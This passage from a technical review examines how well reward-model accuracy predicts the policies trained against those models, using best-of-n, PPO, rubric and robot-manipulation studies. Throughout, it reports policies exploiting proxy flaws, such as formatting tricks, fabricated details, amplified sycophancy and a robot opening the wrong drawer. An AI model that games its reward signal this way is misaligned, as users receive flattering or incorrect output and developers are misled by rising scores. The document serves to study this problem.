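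A narrow range can weaken a positive correlation but would not normally reverse it. With nine models, chance could explain the reversal. Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to do well on RewardBench. Consistent with this, Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves.

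Frick and colleagues built their own benchmark, PPE, partly from 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors on answers from 20 models. Of the measures they calculated from these votes, plain pairwise accuracy best predicted the final ratings, with a reported correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to about 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

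Agreement with the voters' overall ranking of the 20 models had almost no correlation with the ratings. Training depends on the reward model's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one by the same model, and a reward model can learn which models people like without having that ability.

The other part of PPE has 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts, with answers or code that a program can check. Frick and colleagues used it to run best-of-32 against each reward model, which measures improvement directly. The results predicted the voters' ratings less well than pairwise accuracy on the human votes did. Best-of-32 is a different optimizer from DPO, and the improvement was measured in correctness rather than in what voters like. Improvement measured with one optimizer and one true objective may predict the result of another combination less well than agreement with the right people's judgements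 does.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models are language models that write out an assessment of two responses before naming the better one. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. They trained a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO using each model as the judge. The reward rose in both runs, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse as training went on.

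The written assessments suggested a cause. In one illustrative case, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and a judge compares a sympathetic response with a cold, clinical one. The judge picks the sympathetic response because it has bullet points. The verdict is correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts may learn to add bullet points.

To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, based on the human labels and, where available, the labelers' comments. Gemini then checked whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive differences. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's verdicts were correct 74.7% of the time, but 59% of those correct verdicts had explanations that failed the check. It therefore gave both a correct verdict and an explanation that passed on only 30.6% of pairs, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

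They calculated how well accuracy and this stricter score predicted the average test results of the trained policies:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Accuracy with matching reasons |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 |

This large contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The correlations appear to rest on seven judges, and the other six are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, each in its original form and after two kinds of further training. For those six, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score, so the stricter score is still ahead, but by a much smaller margin. Accuracy was also unlikely to correlate well on HelpSteer3 because of the same narrow range problem as before, with all seven judges between 72.9% and 76.3%.

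The stricter score can also rank models of similar quality in the wrong order. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts, without checking its reasons, raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered its stricter score from 44.5% to 40.1%. Yet the policy trained with this version had a marginally higher average test score than the policy trained with the original model, 59.4 compared with 59.1.

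Checking a judge's reasons works only if the judge writes them, and it requires a strong model to supply the references. In a test on 53 cases, Gemini's checks agreed well with people's (F1 score of 0.90). But Gemini also wrote the references, so the check might partly reward judges for reasoning like Gemini. When Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, at most 6% of its correct verdicts failed the check on any of the three benchmarks.

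### How few models the correlations rest on

A correlation across reward models uses one data point per model, however many prompts or votes went into each point. The intervals below use Fisher's transformation, a standard method that treats the reward models as independent draws from a larger population.

| Study | Quantities compared | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
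| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark score and best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Kim and colleagues | Strict three-against-three score and PPO | 10 | 0.86 | 0.51 to 0.97 |
| Frick and colleagues | PPE score and votes after DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues | HelpSteer3 accuracy and PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues | HelpSteer3 accuracy with matching reasons and PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

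These intervals are probably too narrow, because many of the reward models share a base model or training data. The 90 pairings of Wen and colleagues have the same problem, because they all come from ten reward models. The figure of 0.77 is probably too high, since Frick and colleagues tried many measures on the same nine policies and emphasized the one that did best.

Only the best-of-n result is based on a large sample. The studies of training are small because each data point requires a training run. Scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes only about eight minutes, so accuracy is worth measuring even if it only eliminates bad candidates.

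The 17 PPO runs of Malik and colleagues suggest how much improvement a developer can lose by relying on accuracy to choose a reward model. The best reward model raised the policy's average score by 6.6 points, from 54.1 to 60.7. Choosing the model with the highest benchmark score from the nine well-matched reward models would have gained 5.7 points, or 86% of the best model's gain. Choosing the highest scorer from all 17 would have gained 0.4 points, or 6%.

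## When the ranking of proxies reverses

A less accurate proxy can produce the better policy, and whether it does may depend on the optimization pressure. Take the five-option example again, and let proxy C score the options worth 4 and 5 correctly but reverse the order of the other three:

| True value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under proxy B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Score under proxy C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

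C orders seven of the ten pairs correctly and has a correlation of 0.6 with the true values, compared with nine pairs and 0.9 for B. But their results change places as the shortlist grows:

| Options on the shortlist | Fraction recovered, B | Fraction recovered, C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 80% | 87% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |

C makes mistakes only among the three worst options. Only one in ten shortlists of three consists entirely of those options, and no shortlist of four or more does.

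### Accuracy grades a proxy at very weak pressure

If proxy scores and true values were jointly normal, the ranking could never reverse, because at every n each proxy would recover a fraction of the possible gain equal to its correlation with true value. In other cases, pairwise accuracy measures a proxy at only one level of optimization pressure, where it chooses between two candidates.

Suppose the true values of two candidates differ by Δ. A random pick yields the midpoint on average, so picking the better one gains Δ/2 and picking the worse one loses Δ/2. Averaging over all pairs gives

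fraction recovered with two candidates = 2 × (weighted accuracy) − 1

where weighted accuracy counts each pair in proportion to its Δ. The differences between the ten pairs of options add up to 20. B misorders one pair with a difference of 1, so its weighted accuracy is 95% and it recovers 90%. C misorders three pairs, with differences of 1, 1 and 2, so its weighted accuracy is 80% and it recovers 60%.

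Ordinary accuracy weights every pair equally, so it can differ somewhat from weighted accuracy. Neither indicates which mistakes would still affect a choice among a thousand candidates.

### How two curves cross

Best-of-n uses only the proxy's ranking, so its result depends on the average true value of the responses at each percentile of that ranking. *Whether or Where?* (2026) builds a warning signal for best-of-n from this relationship. Averaged over all percentiles, the true value equals the base policy's average for every proxy. So if one proxy's responses have a higher average true value than another's at some percentiles, they must have a lower one at others.

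From the lowest rank to the highest, the true values under B minus those under C are −2, 0, 2, 1 and −1, so the sign changes twice. Khalaf and colleagues use a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin to bound how many times a single best-of-n curve can change direction, and the same theorem bounds how many times two curves can cross. If the difference changes sign k times, the curves cross at most k − 1 times after n = 1, where they always meet. With one sign change, the same proxy leads at every n above 1. A reversal needs at least two, as when one proxy has better responses in the middle of its ranking and the other has better ones at both ends.

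The same thing can happen when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right. A strict checker gives its top score to 20% of the right answers and to none of the wrong ones, and treats all other answers alike. A lenient checker gives its bottom score to 60% of the wrong answers and to none of the right ones, and treats all other answers alike. With ties broken at random, the strict checker picks the right answer from a pair of one right and one wrong 60% of the time, and the lenient checker does so 80% of the time. Best-of-n selects a right answer this often:

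| n | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 65% |
| 4 | 64% | 71% |
| 8 | 76% | 71% |
| 16 | 90% | 71% |

The strict checker starts to outperform the lenient one at n = 7. A sample of that size has a good chance of containing an answer the strict checker can confirm, whereas the lenient checker cannot choose among the answers it has not rejected.

The two accuracies, 60% and 80%, equal the areas under the checkers' ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of right answers that score above each threshold against the share of wrong answers that do. Strong selection uses only the start of the curve, where the threshold is highest. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), Dorner and colleagues worked out how a verifier's ROC curve determines the trade-off between accuracy and compute.

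For reward models, the best-of-n formula d(a − b·d) gives a simple crossing condition. Two proxies with constants a₁, b₁ and a₂, b₂ produce the same gold reward at

d = (a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂)

The curves cross at a positive distance only if the proxy with the larger a also has the larger b. That proxy improves the policy faster at first but falls behind after the crossing.

As an invented example, suppose one proxy has a = 1.0 and b = 0.30, and another has a = 0.8 and b = 0.15. Their curves cross at d = 1.33, a KL divergence of 1.8 nats, which is close to best-of-15. The first proxy's gold reward keeps rising until about best-of-43, so a developer who tracked only that curve would see no sign that the second proxy had overtaken it. The second proxy's gold reward peaks near best-of-3,300 with a gain of 1.07, and at that point the first proxy's gain has fallen to 0.53.

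### Errors among the best responses

Wen and colleagues tested which responses a benchmark should compare. They ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward and split the ranking into groups. For each test pair, they drew the better response from one group and the worse from another. They then calculated how well accuracy on these pairs predicted the fraction recovered.

Accuracy best predicted the results of best-of-n when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones, and the results of PPO when they compared top responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so the policy comes to produce responses that the gold model ranks higher, and agreement on those responses matters more.

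This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because their best-of-n runs used n = 1,280, which is strong selection by most standards. A weak proxy may pick middling responses even from a pool of that size. They also did not measure how far PPO had moved the policy, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the kind of optimizer from the effect of the amount of optimization pressure.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive how much errors matter at each level of the ranking. They consider the policy that multiplies the base policy's probabilities by exp(b·score). They measure the true value of a response by its percentile among the base policy's responses, which makes the average true value equal to the win rate against the base policy. They also assume that the proxy only rearranges these percentiles. The KL divergence is then the same for every proxy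 at a given b, and the average true value is

∫ t(u)·exp(b·u) du / ∫ exp(b·u) du

Here t(u) is the true percentile of the responses at percentile u of the proxy's ranking, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. As the pressure b rises, the factor exp(b·u) shifts more of the average's weight to the highest proxy scores. Reversing the order of the best 10% of responses lowers the average exp(0.9·b) times as much as reversing the worst 10%, which is about 2.5 times as much at b = 1 and about 8,000 times at b = 10.

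Their formula can be used to compare two extreme proxies. One reverses the order of the best 10% of responses and ranks the rest correctly, so it orders 99% of pairs correctly. The other ranks the best 10% correctly and reverses the order of the remaining 90%, so it orders only 19% of pairs correctly.

| Pressure b | KL divergence, nats | Fraction recovered, best 10% reversed | Fraction recovered, worst 90% reversed |
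|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 100% | −38% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 97% | 36% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 94% | 76% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 91% | 91% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 84% | 100% |

The proxy with 19% accuracy makes the policy worse under weak pressure and takes the lead at about 2.4 nats.

Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the most weight to responses with high proxy scores, whatever their true quality. A terrible response with a top score therefore does more damage than two excellent responses in the wrong order. This conflicts with their conclusion that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among high-quality responses. Ranking the best responses correctly, which they conclude is enough to train a policy well, is enough only if no bad response scores above them. The theorem also assumes that equally good responses always get the same proxy score, which excludes ordinary noise and biases such as a preference for length.

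The experiments used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for judging the responses to a prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt. To refine it, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two responses and asked it to turn the differences between them into criteria. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base against each set of rubrics, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

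| Rubric | Accuracy on strong responses | Accuracy on weak responses | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

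The rubrics refined with one good pair were slightly more accurate on weak responses than those refined with one great pair but produced worse policies, which is a small reversal of the expected kind. The last two rows don't fit that expectation, because the diverse pairs lowered accuracy on strong responses and still produced better policies. Across the five kinds of rubric, the win rate on general prompts correlates at 0.97 with accuracy on strong responses and at 0.79 with accuracy on weak ones, but five points are too few to establish that difference.

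Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so the accuracies on strong responses can all be below 50%. Rubrics with more criteria produce fewer ties, which may explain some of the improvement. In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then got rapidly worse. Policies trained on repeatedly refined, diverse rubrics held their level for much longer, so the gap between proxies grew with optimization pressure.

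### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A proxy can also produce worse results than another because training against it changes the policy too slowly. Razin and colleagues attribute this to low reward variance. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model with any level of accuracy can have high or low reward variance.

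A simplified policy shows why variance matters. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response y, and exponentiates and rescales these numbers to get the probabilities π(y). Let r(y) be the reward and J its average. Raising the logit of y changes J at the rate π(y)·(r(y) − J). The squared length of the whole gradient is therefore

Σ π(y)²·(r(y) − J)² ≤ Σ π(y)·(r(y) − J)²

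because no probability exceeds 1. The right-hand side is the reward variance. If the scores of likely responses are nearly equal, the objective is almost flat in every direction and each training step changes the policy very little.

Razin and colleagues prove that a gradient that is small at the start does not grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. For policies that generate text token by token, the time needed to raise the average of any reward, including the true reward, by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as (reward variance)^(−1/3). Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore multiplies this lower bound by ten. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

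They prove that, with the simplified policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy arbitrarily slowly. For any starting policy, their construction gives every response a score between 0 and some tiny number, in exactly the right order. A second reward model gives one excellent response a score of 1 and all the others scores close to 0, in the wrong order. With N possible responses, its accuracy can be as low as 2/N, but it trains the policy in a time roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability of the excellent response.

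The five-option equivalent is a proxy that ranks the option worth 5 first and reverses the order of the other four. It orders only four of the ten pairs correctly and, on average, recovers none of the possible gain when choosing from a random shortlist of two, but it always picks the best option when choosing from all five.

The slow construction does not affect best-of-n, for which a perfectly accurate proxy is always optimal. In training, developers usually rescale rewards, which would undo uniform shrinkage. But rescaling does not help if most of the spread in rewards comes from responses the policy hardly ever produces, or from differences between prompts.

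To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to follow instructions. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward and trained five proxies on its labels. For each proxy, they varied the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself, and took the other pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They built a sixth proxy by dividing the gold reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserves the order of the responses to each prompt. They rescaled every reward model to unit variance over a common set of prompts and responses, and trained the policy with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO.

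| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Rank by gold gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
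| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | – |

The ranks in the last column follow from the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report. The perfectly accurate proxy came fifth out of six. Among the five trained proxies, the most accurate one on UltraFeedback produced the smallest gain.

In the first couple of epochs, a proxy also raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself did, so the fraction recovered was above 1. The gold reward has a lower variance than any of the five trained proxies. Its total variance is 1 after rescaling and its variance within prompts is 0.256, so about three quarters of its variance comes from differences between prompts, which give the policy no information about which response to prefer. The advantage disappeared with longer training, as the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

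This reversal depends on measuring optimization pressure in training steps. When Razin and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL divergence instead, accurate reward models usually did better, reaching a given gold reward with a smaller change to the policy. A developer with a fixed training budget might therefore choose a different proxy than one with a fixed KL budget.

Across the six proxies, reward variance had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the gold gain after one epoch, compared with 0.20 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. This difference comes from the artificial proxy. The five trained proxies have the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so without the artificial one, both measures have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain. The experiment shows that variance can matter when someone deliberately removes it, but not that it matters more than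 accuracy among ordinary reward models.

The relationship was weaker in the other four versions of the experiment, which all used Pythia-1B:

| Version | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.71 | 0.20 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Policy first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.09 | 0.37 | −0.77 | 0.37 |
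| Different gold reward model | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.60 | 0.71 |
| Different rescaling of rewards | 0.31 | 0.54 | −0.37 | 0.71 |

With six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these correlations does. Variance correlated much more strongly with the rise in the proxy's own score, at 0.77 or higher in every version but one. This fits the theory, which describes how fast optimization moves, not whether it moves in a useful direction.

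The choice of algorithm probably matters too. GRPO, a popular alternative to RLOO, normally divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would largely undo the shrinkage that Razin and colleagues used to make their sixth proxy.

The negative correlations for UltraFeedback suggest measuring accuracy on responses from the policy to be trained. Wen and colleagues found only partial support for this. They measured accuracy on responses from each of four models. Accuracy on responses from the policy's own model was the best predictor for PPO, with a rank correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for the other three models, but the worst for best-of-n, with 0.64 compared with 0.68 to 0.70.

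### Different policies and different optimizers

A proxy's reward variance depends on which responses a policy is likely to produce, so a proxy can suit one policy and not another. Razin and colleagues prove this with two reward models, each of which rewards a single excellent response that the other does not. A policy that almost never produces the rewarded response learns extremely slowly, even if another policy with the same starting true reward learns quickly.

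They also trained six policies against four public reward models. The first row of the table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, and the other rows give the increase in gold reward after two epochs.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
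| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Three reward models each came first for at least one policy. But the one with the highest RewardBench score came first for four of the six policies, and achieved 84% and 87% of the best gain for the other two. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy but always finished last or second to last. The scores it assigned rose the most, but it was too inaccurate for that to improve the policies much.

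Changing only the training algorithm can also alter the ranking. When GRPO replaced RLOO, Pythia-1B's gain under GRM-Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.148 to 0.067, the lowest of the four. In a clearer case, the Llama-based reward models that led the RewardBench 2 comparison under best-of-16 barely improved the policy under PPO.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explores the effect of the optimizer in a model small enough to calculate exactly. A policy has five possible outputs:

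| Output | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Proxy that overrates rare outputs | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Proxy that overrates a common output | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.31. Three optimizers act on it. One reweights the outputs exponentially by proxy score, with a pressure of up to 20. Another is best-of-n, with n up to 4,096. The third is a simple stand-in for changing a prompt. It can only shift probability along one fixed direction, towards c, d and e or towards a, and only by a limited amount. These are the average true rewards at full pressure:

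| Optimizer | Proxy that overrates rare outputs | Proxy that overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential reweighting | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited shift | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With the proxy that overrates rare outputs, reweighting peaks at 0.67 and best-of-n peaks at 0.68 (at n = 8) before they begin to concentrate on d and e. The limited shift cannot concentrate on e, so it ends with the highest true reward. The limited shift does not protect against the other proxy in this way, because a is already the policy's most common output. The best optimizer at full pressure therefore depends on where the proxy's errors are.

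The example also shows that the choice of test pairs can reverse a ranking by accuracy. If each pair of distinct outputs counts once, the proxy that overrates a common output orders six of the ten pairs correctly, and the other proxy orders five. If pairs are weighted by how often the starting policy would produce them, the first proxy's accuracy is 21% and the other's is 94%. The proxy with 94% accuracy does better under all three optimizers, so the second weighting gives the correct ranking.

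Distance from the starting policy is not enough to predict the damage either. *Optimizing the Score* gives an example with three equally likely outputs that all have a true reward of 0. The proxy overrates one of them. A policy 0.28 nats away from the start can put less probability on the overrated output than a policy only 0.013 nats away.

### Evidence that rankings are usually stable

The strongest evidence against frequent reversals comes from Gao and colleagues, who fit reinforcement learning curves that differ only in b across proxy sizes. These curves all meet at a distance of 1, and beyond that point a smaller b always means a higher gold reward. Their fit therefore implies that the ranking by proxy size never changes after the first nat.

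They also hypothesized that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of the combination of model size and data that produced the loss. They compared validation loss with the gold reward at best-of-1,000 and found "some weak evidence" for this. Validation loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than narrow ones. Aouad and colleagues' fits to peak gold reward were similarly regular across proxy sizes and optimizers.

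The proxies in each of these studies came from one model family and learned from one gold reward, so they probably differed more in how many errors they made than in what kind. The ranking of proxies C and B reverses because their errors are in different places, whereas a larger reward model trained on the same labels may make fewer errors everywhere.

Wang and colleagues varied the kind of error while holding accuracy fixed. They trained a Qwen proxy on 3,000 comparisons and a Llama proxy on more data, so that both had an accuracy of 79.8%. The two proxies gave similar results overall. For Qwen policies, the capture index was 0.41 under the Qwen proxy and 0.43 under the Llama proxy. For Llama policies, it was 0.61 and 0.66, respectively.

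But the policies had learned very different faults. Wang and colleagues asked them ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 things that do not exist, such as studies, laws and novels.

| Policy and proxy | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 83% | 10% | 41% |
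| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama proxy | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama before training | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and the Llama proxy gave higher scores to displays of care, such as explaining how to look something up. Neither rewarded correctness. Someone who mainly wants to prevent fabrication would prefer the Llama proxy, but the ranking reverses for someone who wants correct answers, even though accuracy and average gold reward are nearly the same for both proxies.

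The ten reward models of Wen and colleagues give the best indication of how often the most accurate proxy is the wrong choice. Their published mean reciprocal ranks imply that the most accurate of the nine proxies produced the best policy for three to five of the ten gold models under best-of-1,280, and for one to four under PPO. In many of the other cases, the best proxy may have been only slightly better, since the most accurate one usually still ranked near the top.

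These figures measure how often accuracy disagrees with the final result, not how often curves cross. Direct observations of one proxy overtaking another as optimization pressure increases are much rarer. The clearest comes from Razin and colleagues, whose experiments showed a crossing between proxies and the gold reward, with policies of at most 2.8 billion parameters. None of these studies measures how often the true-reward curves of ordinary, independently developed reward models cross.

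## What can be known before optimizing

Before running optimization, a developer can sample responses from the starting policy, score them with the proxy and label them. From these samples, the developer can estimate reward variance, discussed above, and which kinds of response optimization will make more common. It is much harder to guarantee that the true objective will not fall. The known guarantees either require a nearly perfect proxy or cover only policies that stay close to the starting policy.

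### Which outcomes will become more common

The covariance identity given earlier applies to any trait of a response, including an unwanted one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If a share p of the starting policy's responses to a prompt have the trait, its covariance with the proxy score is

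p(1 − p) × (mean score with the trait − mean score without it)

Under weak optimization, the trait therefore becomes more common exactly when responses that have it score higher on average than those that lack it. The change starts slowly if the policy almost never or almost always shows the trait, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

For stronger optimization, one instead compares the averages of the weights from earlier sections. These weights are exp(b·score) under a KL penalty and uⁿ⁻¹ for best-of-n, where u is the percentile in the proxy's ranking. They favour the highest scores more as optimization gets stronger, so a forecast for weak optimization can be wrong for strong optimization.

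Suppose half of a policy's responses correct the user, and these all score 1. The other half agree with the user. Nine in ten of the agreeing responses score 0, and the rest score 4. Agreeing responses average only 0.4, so light optimization makes them rarer, and best-of-4 selects one just 23% of the time. But best-of-14 selects one 51% of the time, and best-of-64 96% of the time, because a large sample nearly always contains a response that scores 4.

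### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts by training robot policies. Its main proxy was Robometer, a reward model that uses eight camera frames and an instruction to estimate the probability that the robot has succeeded. The instruction was to open the middle drawer, and the robot succeeded if it opened that drawer by at least 54 mm. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot missed that threshold and opened the upper drawer at least 20 mm further than it already was. The labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, so they did not depend on any reward model.

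The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and had wrong-object failures 14.1% of the time. These are the changes after training with PPO, in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer recovered 10.2 of a possible 13.9 points in success rate, or about 73%. This figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for the difference between the two gains just reaches zero. But a developer who tracked only the success rate would conclude that Robometer was a useful proxy and miss an even larger increase in wrong-object failures.

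The fraction recovered depends heavily on what counts as the true objective. With three more runs for each reward, the success gains were 10.0 points for Robometer and 14.5 for true completion, so the fraction was 69%. About half of Robometer's additional successes also opened the upper drawer. If we count only successes that leave the upper drawer alone, the gains are 4.8 and 10.8 points, and the fraction falls to 44%. If each wrong-object failure cancels out a success, the proxy recovers nothing.

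Robometer's overall accuracy gave no warning either. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success from the starting policy above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong object, which is barely better than chance. Only 72 of the 424 failures were of this kind, so they had little effect on the overall figure. In most of the others the robot made little progress, and Robometer scored successes above these 91% of the time.

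Successes had a mean score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all executions together 0.32. Both outcomes scored well above average, so both were forecast to become more common, replacing executions that accomplished little. This forecast did not require Robometer to score the wrong drawer above the right one. Luo and colleagues also rescored stored executions with an instruction to open the upper drawer, and Robometer still gave higher scores to those that had opened the middle one. Its scores showed whether the robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the right drawer.

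The harm also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion.

### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues made the Robometer forecast for the drawer task after training, but they fixed their predictions for another task in advance. In that task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position, regardless of colour, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the scores of wrong stacks with those of correct stacks, rather than with those of all executions. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with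 a cube from one of the two positions, here called the second position.

| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted change in wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

In the last row, Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue decoy cube. The policy used the same choice of position for both decoys, so these low scores gave the target's position the higher score when averaged over both decoys. Training on true success eliminated wrong stacks in all three cases.

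The choice of comparison group was essential because wrong stacks scored above the average of all executions in every row, so the rule that worked for the drawer would have predicted an increase each time. Luo and colleagues worked out the right comparison before training, from the starting policy's behaviour. Anyone else who uses the method needs to know beforehand which outcomes the policy trades off against each other.

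The check was correct for all nine combinations of reward, starting policy and placement tested across the two tasks. Five combinations showed an increase relative to training on the true objective, and four did not. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. This is a good record, but eight of the nine combinations used some version of Robometer.

Forecasts of the size of a change are less reliable. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's executions until the average proxy score matched the level reached in training. For Robometer on the drawer task, this predicted a 9.7-point rise in success and a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures; the measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For a reward based on a classifier of successful executions, it predicted a 33.3-point rise in success, but the measured rise was 15.9 points. The calculation also requires the proxy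 gain, which is unknown before training, and it cannot account for behaviour that the starting policy never produced.

The direction check took 120 to 512 labelled executions, compared with 5,040 executions for one training run. Its main weakness is that someone must think of the failure beforehand to label it.

In this case the check also suggested a repair. After each simulated execution, Luo and colleagues returned the objects not named in the instruction to their original positions, re-rendered the frames and scored them with Robometer. Wrong-object failures on the drawer task then averaged 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. A simpler rule, giving no reward if any other object moved, failed badly because nearly all successful executions moved another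 drawer slightly.

### How soon a failure takes over

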